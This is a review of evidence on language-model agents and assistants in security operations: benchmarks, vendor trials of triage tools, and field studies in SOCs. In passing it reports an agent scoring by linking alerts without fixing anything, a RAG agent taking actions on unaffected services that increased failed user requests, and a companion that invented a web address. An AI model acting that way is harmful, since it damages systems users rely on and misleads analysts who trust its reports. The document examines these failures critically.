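*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a system that keeps changing. About 60 faults arrive over an hour, followed by half an hour without new ones. About six are active at a time. Some come from faulty updates to the code or settings, which the agent can reverse or correct. Software activates the agent every two minutes and gives it all the alerts so far and the agent's own notes.

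Each fault has three stages. Let *a*, *b* and *c* equal 1 if the agent links the fault's alerts to an incident, names the exact cause, and repairs the fault while it is still active. Otherwise they equal 0. Then:

Score = 100 × the average of (*a* + *ab* + *abc*) ÷ 3 over all faults.

The score is halved if the agent tries a forbidden operation, such as reading protected passwords. One agent linked 77% of the faults to incidents and scored about 26, even though it named no causes and repaired nothing.

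The best of the ten methods scored 41.3. A list of fixed rules without any language model scored 33.5, more than most of the language-model agents. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults on average, and only three faults in the main test passed all three stages.

These repair rates are weak evidence of what agents can do with more time. Each fault disappeared after four to twelve minutes, and the typical successful repair took seven to thirteen. In shorter tests with only five faults, all of which stayed until the end, one agent repaired half the faults, compared with 0.6% in the full test. Tian and colleagues also used two inexpensive models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, so stronger models might do better.

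The winning method, Keep-agent, used fixed rules to group alerts and a language model to diagnose faults and plan repairs. A second method, RAG, used the same model in the same way but also used it to group the alerts. Keep-agent scored 41.3 with Kimi K2.5 and 31.3 with GPT-5.6 Luna, while RAG scored 23.5 and 8.2. These results support the evidence from triage that fixed rules can help sort alerts, even if they hurt when they limit the search for a cause.

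SRE-Marathon measures the damage that attempted repairs cause. It records actions on services that the incident had not affected, and it compares the number of failed or slow user requests with the number in a run where nobody intervened. When retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) with Kimi K2.5 handled the incidents, users had about 50% more failed or slow requests than when nobody intervened. Nearly half of its 68 actions were on services with no active fault.

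The comparison is noisy, however. An agent that took no actions appeared to reduce the number of failed or slow requests by 7%. Another took only five actions in three runs and appeared to increase the number by 24%. Each comparison used only one run without intervention, and several more would show how much of the apparent harm is chance.

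## Controlled experiments with security analysts and IT administrators

When Tsegai and colleagues had agents triage 1,247 alerts, no analyst checked the verdicts. In many workplaces an analyst or administrator checks the software's answers, so the outcome also depends on whether that person notices mistakes. Controlled experiments can measure this. In most of the trials published since 2024, people with an AI tool were faster and more accurate than those without it. But companies that sell such tools ran or supported most of the trials. Microsoft's phishing trial was also the only one with mistakes planted in the tool's advice to test whether people would catch them.

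### Microsoft's phishing triage trial

A large company's employees can report hundreds or thousands of suspicious emails a week, most of them harmless. Microsoft has an agent that labels each reported email as malicious or harmless and explains why. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), who works for Microsoft, tested the agent before its general release with 167 security analysts from outside the company.

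The experiment used real emails that Microsoft employees had reported. In a random sample of 93, experts judged 11 to be malicious. The agent had labelled all 93 correctly, so Bono reversed some labels and replaced their explanations to give the analysts mistakes to catch. For example, a malicious email that imitated Microsoft 365 got the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 message.

Each analyst judged 25 emails. The agent's labels were right for four malicious and 19 harmless emails. One further malicious email carried the label "harmless", and one harmless email carried the label "malicious". This gave the agent a precision and recall of 80%, close to what Microsoft measures internally on large samples. Bono assigned the analysts to three groups:

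- **Control (52 analysts)** read the emails in random order and heard nothing about AI.
- **Blind (59)** read the five emails labelled malicious first, without knowing that an agent had sorted them.
- **Aware (56)** read them in the same order as the Blind group and also saw the labels and explanations. They knew that about 80% of "malicious" labels and 95% of "harmless" labels were correct.

The analysts worked from screenshots, the text of each email and a list of its links. They could not go back and change an answer. Pay ranged from $35 for an honest attempt to $85 for the top tenth, based on speed and accuracy combined.

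According to the paper, analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, and their F1 score was 77% higher. The Aware group read all 25 emails, but Bono calculated both figures using only their answers on emails labelled malicious, as if the agent had closed the rest unread, as the product does. The figures also assume that the agent makes no mistakes. The last column below shows the results without that assumption.

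| Measure | Control | Aware, error-free agent | Aware, agent with 80% precision and recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Recall | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| F1 score | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Malicious emails found per minute, compared with control | 1 | 6.5 | 5.0 |

Much of the improvement follows from the assumptions. In the sample, an analyst who reads every email opens between eight and nine for each malicious one. An analyst who reads only the emails that an error-free agent has flagged opens only malicious ones and cannot raise a false alarm, so precision is 100% by definition. Bono attributes 83% of the gain in speed to hiding the other emails and 17% to the labels and explanations. If a fifth of all reported emails were malicious and the agent had 80% precision and recall, the gain would be 3.1-fold.

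The agent's perfect record on 11 malicious emails is also weak evidence that it never misses one. An agent with a true recall of 80% would catch all 11 about 9% of the time.

The agent alone would have an F1 score of 0.80, compared with 0.77 in the last column, where analysts reviewed its alarms. The analysts raised precision by rejecting some false alarms, but they also rejected 12% of the correct ones.

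### What analysts did when the agent was wrong

The most useful result of the trial for judging reliability is how often analysts gave a wrong answer for each kind of email:

| Email and agent's label | Aware, wrong answers | Control, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, labelled malicious | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless, labelled harmless | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless, labelled malicious | 54% | 48% |
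| Malicious, labelled harmless | 46% | 17% |

When the agent wrongly labelled an email harmless, 46% of analysts who saw the label missed the attack, compared with 17% of controls. Each analyst saw only one such email, so the gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 46 percentage points, but it is unlikely to be due to chance. The same readiness to accept the "harmless" label also cut false alarms on harmless emails from 35% to 14%.

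This pattern is an example of automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as relying too much on automated output and discounting evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that researchers distinguish errors of commission, where people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem the aid did not flag. Errors of omission are usually worse in triage.

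Bono concludes that analysts did not "rubber-stamp" the agent's malicious labels. The Aware group spent 53% more time than controls on malicious emails and was not significantly more likely to accept a false alarm. The evidence about time is reasonable, but the evidence about false alarms is weak because both groups got about half of them wrong and the trial was too small to rule out a 20-point difference.

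The order of the emails and their labels may both have contributed to the 46%. The Aware group read all the flagged emails first, so its members had reason to expect nothing malicious after the fifth. The Blind group read the emails in the same order without labels, so its miss rate would help separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't report it.

The scoring also made it sensible to trust a "harmless" label. Analysts earned four points for correctly answering "malicious" and one for correctly answering "harmless". If an email has a probability *p* of being malicious, the two answers earn 4*p* and 1 − *p* points on average, so "harmless" scores higher whenever *p* is below 0.2. The analysts knew that the label was wrong only 5% of the time, so an analyst in a hurry could accept it without a close look and expect to do well.

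A centre may weigh the errors differently. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, give the general rule, which is to escalate when the probability of an attack is at least

*C*(false alarm) ÷ (*C*(false alarm) + *C*(missed attack)),

where *C* is the cost of each error. At the cost ratio of 100 to 1 used earlier, the threshold is about 1%, so a 5% chance of error would be a good reason to read every email labelled harmless.

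### Whether the agent should close "harmless" emails unread

Bono argues that the trial supports the product's policy of closing emails labeled "harmless" without human review. Analysts usually agree with that label, so asking them to read the emails takes a lot of time and adds little protection.

The trial's own figures allow a check on the protection part. Let *r* be the agent's recall. Analysts confirm 88% of its correct alarms. If they also read the emails labelled harmless, they catch 54% of the attacks that the agent missed. Overall recall is then:

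- Closing "harmless" emails unread: 0.88*r*.
- Reading everything with the labels visible: 0.88*r* + 0.54(1 − *r*).

If the agent's recall is 80%, a policy of closing emails unread would catch 0.88 × 0.8 = 0.704, or about 70%, of malicious emails. Reading every email would catch another 0.54 × 0.2 = 0.108, for a total of about 81%. Controls, who had no agent, caught 79%. Out of 1,000 malicious emails, the policy would miss about 296, analysts without the agent would miss 210, and analysts who read everything with its help would miss 188.

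The policy matches unaided analysts when 0.88*r* = 0.79, where *r* is the agent's recall, so the agent needs a recall of about 90%. That is ten points higher than the recall Bono used to imitate the real product. The break-even point may be as high as about 93%, because the control group's results for each kind of email imply a recall of 82% rather than 79%.

Bono found no statistically significant difference in recall between the policy group and the control group, and concluded that the policy increased speed without reducing protection. The raw difference was nine points, or four after adjusting for the analysts' experience. Both exceed the three points that Bono had suggested as an acceptable margin. The trial was too small to rule out a loss of more than ten points, so it does not show that the policy is safe.

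The argument about time is stronger. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, of which 118 are malicious, as in the sample, and the agent has 80% precision and recall. It flags 118 emails and leaves 882, about 24 of them malicious. The paper's times per email, which it labels as seconds but which add up only as minutes, suggest the following:

- Reviewing the flagged emails takes about five and a half hours and catches 83 attacks, or roughly four minutes per attack.
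- Reading the other 882 takes about 26 hours and catches 13 more attacks, or roughly two hours per attack. It also produces about 120 false alarms.

Few centres would spend 26 hours that way if the analysts had other alerts waiting. But two hours is worth spending if the email would have led someone to give away the password to the payroll system. If the employee who reported the email hears that it was harmless, she may go back and open the link.

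As a compromise, analysts could read a random sample of the emails labelled "harmless" without seeing the label. Controls missed only 17% of the planted attacks, so analysts who read all the remaining emails this way might raise overall recall to about 87%, though with many more false alarms. Even a small sample would help a centre estimate the agent's recall on its own mail, which it needs to know before deciding whether the policy is safe.

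### How the form of advice affects reliance

The strength of automation bias varies with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, first alone and then with AI advice. They abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice in 38 of 560 cases, or about 7%, and corrected a mistake after good advice in 29 cases.

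The 7% and 46% figures are not directly comparable, because the 7% is a share of all cases, including those where the advice was right, while the 46% covers only emails that the agent had wrongly labelled harmless. As a share of all 25 emails, the extra misses in the phishing trial come to about 1%. People can therefore miss many of the attacks that the software misses even when the error rate across the whole workload is very low.

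The pathology experts had also committed to an answer before they saw the advice. *Trusting the Tool* reports that earlier research found this reduces over-reliance. Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone, but otherwise they can increase it. In the phishing trial, the false explanations fitted the emails well, so an analyst had to examine the links and other evidence to find the mistake.

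A small experiment on security alerts supports the same conclusion. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) gave 12 analysts and 12 graduate students the same kind of AI recommendation with four kinds of explanation. Accuracy was 65% with a confidence bar, 71% with a short written rationale, 78% with a panel showing what would change the recommendation, and 82% with a confidence bar and an optional rationale. People read the written rationales fastest, and novices sometimes accepted them uncritically.

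Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, did not include a comparison group working without AI, so the results don't show whether any of these designs beats working alone. Rajhans also doesn't report how often the recommendations were wrong, so it is unclear whether the better designs helped people reject bad advice or only persuaded them to accept good advice.

### The Security Copilot trials

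Microsoft has run trials of Security Copilot, a language-model assistant built into its security and administration software. In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (2024), Edelman, Bono and colleagues tested 149 people without security training and 147 professionals from a staffing agency. Both groups investigated staged incidents, including a ransomware attack and a financial fraud that began with a hijacked mailbox. Participants answered questions about what had happened and wrote a summary.

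Bono and Xu (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, recruited 182 people through the freelance marketplace Upwork and analysed the results of 181. Participants worked in a simulated small organisation on tasks such as finding out which access rule had blocked a user's sign-in or why a laptop broke company policy. Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, also recruited through Upwork, enrolling 162 identity administrators, who manage accounts and sign-in rules. They tested an agent that suggests changes to those rules.

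| Participants | Average score without the tool | Average score with it | Change in score | Change in time, at equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security novices | 7.15 of 15 | 9.67 | +35% | −26% |
| Security professionals | 9.07 of 15 | 9.74 | +7% | −23% |
| IT administrators | 5.18 of 11 | 6.97 | +34.53% | −29.79% |
| Identity administrators | 1.80 of 4 | 2.66 | +48% | −43% |

Accuracy improved much more for novices than for professionals, who gained a modest 7%. Microsoft nevertheless called the professionals' results "astounding" in its brochure *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment*. Nearly all of the professionals' gain came from questions about what a malicious script did. Copilot made no clear difference to their answers about the facts of the incident or the right response, and they took 26% longer on the questions about the response. Edelman and colleagues suggest they were slower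 because Copilot often took more than 20 seconds to open.

The IT administrators gained most on open questions, where they reported about two and a half times as many relevant facts as the control group. On multiple-choice questions, their accuracy did not improve significantly, and they took 25% longer. A helpdesk whose staff mostly look up single facts should therefore expect a smaller gain than the headline figure.

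The researchers calculated the time savings by fitting a straight line to the control group's times and scores, then using it to predict how long controls would have needed to match the Copilot group's accuracy. For the IT administrators, the prediction was 63 minutes, compared with 44 minutes for the Copilot group. This is a fair way to avoid rewarding people who give up early, but the 63 minutes is an estimate. In the novice trial, controls actually finished only about five minutes later than Copilot users, partly because many controls gave up.

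Participants were poor judges of how much time Copilot saved them. Novices thought it had saved them 38 minutes on average. Of the IT administrators, 42% thought it had saved them more than half an hour, but the estimated saving was 18 minutes. Almost all participants wanted to use Copilot again, but such surveys are not a reliable way to calculate what the tool is worth.

The tasks and scoring favoured Copilot in several ways. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks closely matched what Copilot was built to do, and that real analysts must also work out which questions to ask. The professionals had to work without their usual tools. For the incident summaries, Copilot users could paste in the software's own version. A language model graded the summaries by counting how many of 15 key facts each one contained, but its instructions didn't ask it to look for unsupported claims. A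 summary with ten correct facts and three invented ones would have earned the same content score as one with ten correct facts and no inventions.

In the identity trial, participants could leave out up to half of the new users they were meant to add to a security policy and still earn full marks. On the hardest task, finding gaps in an organisation's basic sign-in protections, the agent raised the average F1 score from 0.15 to 0.46. That is a large improvement, but an administrator who did no further checking could still leave important gaps open.

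Both trials with administrators let everyone use other AI tools, and a quarter of the IT control group did so, mostly ChatGPT. Those results therefore measure what Microsoft's product adds to the tools people already have. None of these trials measured how often users accepted a wrong answer from the tool, and Bono and colleagues list over-reliance among the things they did not study.

### Google's study of incident summaries

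Google checked incident summaries for false statements. For *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (2025), Kramer, Rosique and colleagues recruited 18 of the company's security analysts and selected 50 real incidents from 2022 and 2023. Analysts end an investigation by writing a short summary for managers, auditors and lawyers. The researchers had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, write summaries from the same case notes.

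Fifteen analysts read the notes and compared the model's summary with the original human summary, without knowing which was which. They preferred the human summary in 128 of 211 comparisons (61%). They found that the model had left out important details in 35% of cases and included inaccuracies in 42%. One summary implied that security software had blocked some malware before it ran, when the first stage had run. Another left out that there was no evidence anyone had used an exposed key.

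The original, human-written summaries also had gaps. In 41% of comparisons, analysts said the model's version had better or more complete detail, but they mentioned factual errors in the human version only 4% of the time. The model may have left out some details because it was instructed to write two or three sentences and avoid technical words. Newer models would probably do better, so these error rates are a poor guide to current products.

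Fifteen analysts then wrote summaries of other incidents, either from scratch or by editing the model's draft. They reported correcting at least one factual error in 59% of the 75 drafts, and typically changed about a quarter of the text. Editing a draft took 250 seconds on average, compared with 310 seconds for writing from scratch, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance in a sample this small. The analysts also had to read unfamiliar case notes first, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

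Two other analysts compared the edited drafts with the original summaries. They preferred the edited drafts in 116 of 150 comparisons, or 77%, and the originals in 17. This is promising, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the model, because analysts had written the originals during their daily work, perhaps under pressure, and the edited versions during a paid experiment. A fairer comparison would have used the summaries that analysts wrote from scratch in the same experiment.

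The final comparison also measured preference, so it is not known how many false statements survived the editing. Kramer and colleagues warn that tired analysts may let some through. One participant pointed out that writing a summary is a chance to check that the investigation has followed every lead. An analyst who only corrects a draft may skip that check.

### Trials from outside the large vendors

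The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry association, ran a trial of a product from Dropzone AI, which supported the project but, according to the alliance, had no influence on the content of the research. The alliance randomly assigned 148 people with security experience to investigate two alerts with or without the product. One alert was about unauthorised access to stored files and the other about failed sign-ins. Those with the product finished the investigations 45% and 61% faster.

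The accuracy figures are harder to interpret because two accounts of them differ. The alliance's announcement gives improvements of 22% and 29%. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives accuracy of 97% against 86% for one alert and 85% against 81% for the other, or improvements of about 13% and 5%. The figures may come from different scores, but neither account explains the difference.

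Virtualization Review also reports that both groups were equally confident, and treats this as a sign that people did not rely too heavily on the tool. Equal confidence is weak evidence of that, because someone who accepts a wrong answer from the tool may feel no more confident than someone who worked it out alone. Each case required a person to confirm a malicious finding, so the trial can't show how well people with the tool would recognise harmless alerts.

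Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, built an assistant that suggests which evidence to examine and shows what counts for and against each type of attack (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025, *ContextBuddy*). It gives no verdict, so the user has no wrong answer to accept. When it made all its suggestions at once, thirteen people without experience in security operations classified network alerts 21.1% more accurately with it and took 24% less time. Results were mixed when it offered suggestions over several rounds. The assistant had learned from simulated analysts, so its value to experienced staff remains untested.

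No independent trial from 2026 seems to have randomly assigned working analysts to triage the same alerts with or without a language model. Microsoft has reported that customers that adopted Security Copilot resolved incidents faster, but it did not assign the product at random. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 practitioners and identifies over-reliance as a central concern.

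Chowdhury and Tanvir simulated how displays of confidence affect triage, using fixed rules in place of people. One rule, meant to represent analysts who trust the display too much, escalated an alert only if the detector's confidence was at least 0.7. That rule missed more attacks, largely because of its higher threshold. The simulation can't show whether real analysts behave that way, but Chowdhury and Tanvir also designed an experiment with human participants that could test this.

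## Language models in working security operations centres

Studies of working security operations centres show a lot about how people use language models, but much less about how often the models are wrong. Researchers can't choose the cases as they would in an experiment, because analysts decide for themselves when to consult a model. They also often lack the right answers, because nobody finds out whether a closed alert was really harmless.

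### What 45 analysts asked

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts worked for eSentire, which monitors other organisations' systems around the clock and helped fund the study. They had volunteered for a pilot and could ask anything, as long as they entered no confidential data. The model could not search the internet or the centre's logs, so it had only its training and what the analysts typed or pasted in.

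About 31% of the queries concerned commands. An analyst might paste in an unfamiliar line of code from an alert and ask what it does. The model typically explained each part and what the whole command seemed intended to do. Another 22% asked for help with writing, such as a clearer description of an incident, and 11% concerned scripts and search patterns. A few of the longest conversations were probably about CVs or performance reviews.

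About 93% of exchanges had three queries or fewer, counting each lone query as an exchange. About 41% of queries stood alone, and the rest formed 532 conversations, three-quarters of which had two or three queries.

Use was also uneven. One analyst sent about 600 queries, almost a fifth of the total, while 34 of the 45 analysts were light users. The number of analysts active in a month rose from 4 in May 2023 to 25 in February 2024. Thirteen analysts used the model for only a month or two. Nine of them showed no sign of frustration, but one stopped after two wrong answers in a row and another after a refusal. Two other analysts kept using the model for months after running into apparent errors, so continued use is not evidence that errors were rare.

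Only about 4% of the queries asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that analysts prefer to decide for themselves. They may be right, but the model could not see the logs, so it was a poor source of verdicts, and the analysts presumably knew this.

An explanation can also imply a verdict. The model's replies about commands often flagged suspicious behaviour and recommended next steps. An analyst who asks only what a command does, and reads that it attempts a login without a password, has more or less received an opinion. The researchers did not grade the replies or measure whether investigations became faster or more accurate.

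### An agent that gathers the evidence

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that researchers built in a university's SOC. It fetches evidence itself, whereas the eSentire analysts had to supply evidence to the model. During 14 months of fieldwork, two doctoral students worked regular shifts as tier-1 analysts and designed the agent, which they call a companion, around that work. The centre's other analysts could use it during the last four months.

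Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, follow an earlier version of the companion through a real alert. A machine on the university's network had contacted an outside website associated with a malicious program. The companion investigated as follows:

1. It found records of the connection in one of the centre's log stores.
2. It looked up the website on VirusTotal, a service that collects the verdicts of many security scanners. Of 95 scanners, 17 flagged the site.
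3. It searched a second log store for the machine's internal address.
4. It looked up which device had been using that address at the time.
5. It looked up the owner of the device.
6. It wrote a report that called the machine probably compromised and recommended isolating it and blocking the website.

Each search needs a value from an earlier one, so an analyst working by hand spends much of a shift copying values from one browser tab to the next. The final judgement takes only a small part of the time.

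All the companion's tools are read-only, so it can run a log search or retrieve a ticket but cannot lock an account or close anything. A bad investigation therefore wastes time but does not directly damage a system, although an analyst who trusts a wrong report could still close an alert about a real attack. The model runs on a computer inside the centre, so user and machine names do not leave the university.

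Analysts could also edit the companion's standing instructions, which set the order of the searches, when to give up on a line of inquiry, and the layout of the report. The researchers allowed this because they had seen colleagues reach the same conclusion about an alert in different ways. Some analysts check every outside address first, for example, while others begin by identifying the machine.

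### Why reuse is not accuracy

The researchers compared the companion's draft with the analyst's final report for 108 tickets. Six analysts had used the companion, and three of them accounted for 100 of the tickets. For 98 tickets (91%), the analysts used at least some of the draft's text in the final report, and for 35 of these they kept the text unchanged.

Analysts accepted the companion's verdicts less often. The table compares each draft verdict with the analyst's. Some of its counts follow from the totals in the paper.

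| Companion's draft verdict | Analyst closed as benign | Analyst closed as uncertain | Analyst closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38 tickets) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

The verdicts matched in 72 cases, or 67%. Analysts changed the verdict in the other 36, making it less serious in 34 of them. Fifteen of the changes concerned alerts about a type of encrypted tunnel that can expose a private machine to the internet. The analysts knew that students at the university often set up such tunnels, but the companion had no tool that could provide this information. The analysts were probably right about most of these alerts, though the same reasoning would also benefit an intruder who used this type of tunnel.

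The first row matters most for missed attacks. The analyst agreed all 38 times the companion judged an alert benign. The companion may have been right each time, but if one of those alerts had come from a real attack and the analyst had believed the draft, the study would have recorded the case as agreement. This is a realistic possibility, because analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial missed far more attacks when software had wrongly labelled them harmless. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that their analysts were not independent judges of accuracy and suggest hiring others to redo some of the tickets.

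The amount of text that analysts reuse also depends on how a report looks. The researchers scored how similar each draft was to the final report. Even a report written from scratch scores about 50%, because it mentions the same machines and addresses. The median score was 69.8% for drafts written under the original instructions, 94.2% under a revised version that changed only the layout, and 98.2% under instructions that analysts had written themselves. Analysts chose which instructions to use and on which tickets, so other differences may have contributed. Still, the figures suggest that a better layout can greatly increase reuse without making the investigation more accurate.

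There is some evidence that analysts checked the drafts. In one case, the companion named a suspicious web address that was not in the alert or any search result. The analyst asked where it had come from and discovered that the model had made it up. In another, the companion reported a malicious program on a machine, but the alert had mentioned that program only as background. The analyst closed the ticket as benign.

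Analysts sent a follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 tickets, but they could have checked the others by reading the record of searches. They also had good reason to be careful, because the centre had not officially approved the tool and managers gave access only to experienced analysts, whom they thought more likely to notice mistakes. New staff with an approved tool might check less.

### Checking without redoing the work

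In the first four weeks after the companion became available, analysts tried it on only three tickets. It reported its search results as text, and analysts did not accept them even though they were correct. One analyst insisted on repeating every search by hand.

The analysts had always attached screenshots to their own reports, so the researchers added software that opens the web page behind each lookup and captures it. Use of the companion then rose quickly, and analysts ran about 48% of the centre's tickets through it over the last four weeks of the study. They kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of the cases that had them.

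The screenshots worked because they came from a different source than the text. A language model can invent a sentence such as "17 scanners flagged this site", and it will look the same as a real result. The companion's model could not produce images, so a picture of the VirusTotal page showed that the lookup had taken place and let the analyst check the claim in seconds.

Banstola and colleagues conclude that people will adopt such a tool only if they can verify its output quickly. The timing supports this, although the study had no comparison group, and the tool's builders worked alongside the analysts and could help them use it. The conclusion also makes sense because a tool saves no time if checking an answer takes as long as finding it.

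But a screenshot verifies only one step. It can show that 17 scanners flagged a website, but not that the machine is infected or what is in logs the companion never searched. In the test by Tsegai and colleagues, agents tended to treat an empty search result as a sign of safety. A screenshot of that result would look genuine even if the search had covered the wrong hour.

Verification also takes knowledge. The student analysts knew what a VirusTotal page looks like and how seriously to take 17 warnings out of 95. An office worker who received the same screenshot from a support tool might find it convincing without being able to judge it.

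In a second field study, analysts also rejected a tool at first and later came to use it. For *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026) placed two doctoral students with the security team of a multinational company for six months. One of their tools turned plain-language requests into log queries. The first version had learned mostly from examples on a vendor's website and couldn't read the alert in question, so it filled the queries with generic or invented values. Analysts complained that it disrupted their work.

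The students added a box for pasting in logs, and the centre's director told analysts to supply examples from their own work. Analysts then used the tool more and found it less disruptive. The vendor's AI query builder had a similar weakness, because it could not access some of the company's most important logs. In both centres, much of the improvement came from adapting the software to local data and habits, which suggests that a product may work well in one SOC and less well in another.

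### How much time the companion saved

Banstola and colleagues estimate that the companion saved its heaviest users 30–50% of their time per ticket. They measured the time from loading a ticket into the companion to closing it. Nobody had timed analysts working without the companion, so the researchers compared these times with the estimates each analyst had given in an interview before it arrived.

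| Analyst | Tickets | Median time with the companion | Analyst's estimate for working by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10–20 minutes |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, or up to an hour for an unfamiliar case |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes for a routine case, 20–30 for a complex one |

These estimates are a weak baseline because people often misjudge time, as many participants in the Security Copilot trials did when asked how much the product had saved them. The analysts also chose which tickets to give the companion. If they chose mostly routine ones, A5 took more than twice as long with it as by hand, but if they chose mostly complex ones, A5 may have saved a little time. The measured times also include interruptions, such as a shift that ended before the analyst closed the ticket, so the companion may have saved more time than the table shows.

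The earlier test of the companion has a better baseline but is very small. The two students who built the companion worked through each of eight real tickets twice, once by hand and once with the companion, and alternated which came first. The paper reports an average time saving of about 40%, while the total of the listed times fell by 36%.

The order made a large difference. When the students worked by hand first, the companion seemed to save 56% of the time, but when they used the companion first, it seemed to save only 4%. Whichever method came second had an advantage, because by then the student knew the case. It is fairer to compare first attempts with first attempts:

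| Average time per ticket | By hand | With the companion |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt at a ticket | 15.9 minutes | 10.0 minutes |
| Second attempt at a ticket | 10.4 minutes | 6.9 minutes |

Both rows show a saving of about a third. But each average covers only four tickets, and the students knew the companion better than anyone else and presumably wanted it to succeed. A saving of that size is plausible for routine tickets at this university, but people who did not build the tool would need to confirm it.

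### Microsoft's comparison of adopters and non-adopters

*Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) used Microsoft data to compare 89 organisations that had started using Security Copilot with 88 that had not. The data covered 95,522 incidents over six months in 2024. Three months after adoption, adopters' mean time to resolution was 30.13% lower than the comparison with non-adopters would predict.

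A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading, because incidents might have become easier or harder for everyone in the meantime. The researchers therefore used a method called difference-in-differences, which treats the change among non-adopters as an estimate of what would have happened to adopters without the product. They compared proportional changes, so the calculation is roughly:

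Estimated reduction = 1 − (adopters' time after ÷ adopters' time before) ÷ (non-adopters' time after ÷ non-adopters' time before).

Suppose the typical time fell from 100 to 84 minutes among adopters and rose from 100 to 120 minutes among non-adopters. The estimated reduction would be 1 − 0.84 ÷ 1.20 = 30%, even though adopters' times fell by only 16%. The estimate is correct only if adopters' times would also have risen by 20% without Copilot.

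To make that more plausible, the researchers paired each adopter with a non-adopter that had seemed about equally likely to buy the product, based on its industry, country and existing Microsoft licences. They also adjusted for features of the incidents, such as severity. These steps can't account for differences that Microsoft did not record. For example, a centre that had just received a larger budget might buy Copilot, hire more analysts and pay for training at the same time, and Copilot's estimated effect would then include the gains from all three.

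The organisations that expected to benefit most were also the most likely to buy Copilot. Bono and colleagues point out both problems and say that the result probably overstates what non-adopters would gain. The main analysis also left out organisations that had used Copilot fewer than 200 times, which would exclude any that tried it and gave up early. Lowering this limit to 100 barely changed the estimate.

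The result is also less certain than its two decimal places suggest. Adopters were about 3% slower than expected in the first month and 13% faster in the second, but neither difference was statistically significant. The third-month reduction was barely significant (*p* = 0.0487), and its standard error implies a plausible range from almost no reduction to about 51%. The delay might mean that analysts needed time to learn the product, as the researchers suggest, but it could also have occurred because adopters were hiring a new team and took three months to do so.

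The study is reasonable evidence that some centres became faster around the time they adopted Copilot. It measured only speed, so it doesn't show that they caught as many attacks as before. Its main analysis also left out incidents that took more than 12 hours to resolve, which probably include many of the most serious ones.

### Claims by companies and individual users

Accounts from single organisations often report larger improvements. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collects forum posts, including one in which a senior analyst wrote that a language model had cut the average time to triage an alert from about 45 minutes to under two. Another user wrote that a product reduced half a million alerts and events a month to between one and three relevant alerts a day.

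Such claims may be true, but nobody outside these organisations has checked them, and people who choose or build a system have an interest in its success. The second claim also omits the most important number, how many real attacks were among the discarded alerts.

In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, the security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees said the company already uses a language model to triage "impossible traveler" alerts, which fire when one account signs in from two distant places a short time apart. This is a sensible place to start, since the alert is narrow and common. The interview gives no error rate for the system, so this claim also calls for caution.

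### What practitioners say

In surveys and interviews, security staff report using language models widely but doubting their reliability. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026) reports on a survey of 536 IT and security professionals by SANS, a security training organisation. Active use of AI in security strategy had risen to 78%, from about 50% a year earlier. However, 63% reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, also well above the previous year's share. Banstola and colleagues cite a study in which 28 professionals from 26 organisations described substantial use alongside concerns about reliability, checking and leaks of confidential data.

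Nath and colleagues examined 892 posts from security forums on the website Reddit, written between December 2022 and September 2025. Opinions depended strongly on the subject:

| Subject | Positive opinions | Negative opinions |
|---|---|---|
| What the tools can do | 174 | 97 |
| Speed and workload | 54 | 10 |
| Reliability | 3 | 55 |
| Working without supervision | 6 | 41 |
| Cost | 5 | 30 |

The count for reliability does not mean that the models were wrong 95% of the time or that 95% of practitioners distrust them. People are more likely to mention reliability after something has gone wrong. The researchers could not verify who the posters were or where they worked, and nearly all the posts came from one forum.

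In a few posts, users said that checking a model's output had cancelled out the time it saved. One wrote that after an employer replaced its automation software with a language-model system, the team spent nearly four times as much effort correcting the model as dealing with incidents. Another had to correct the search patterns that a model wrote for a firewall and wasn't sure whether using the model had saved any time.

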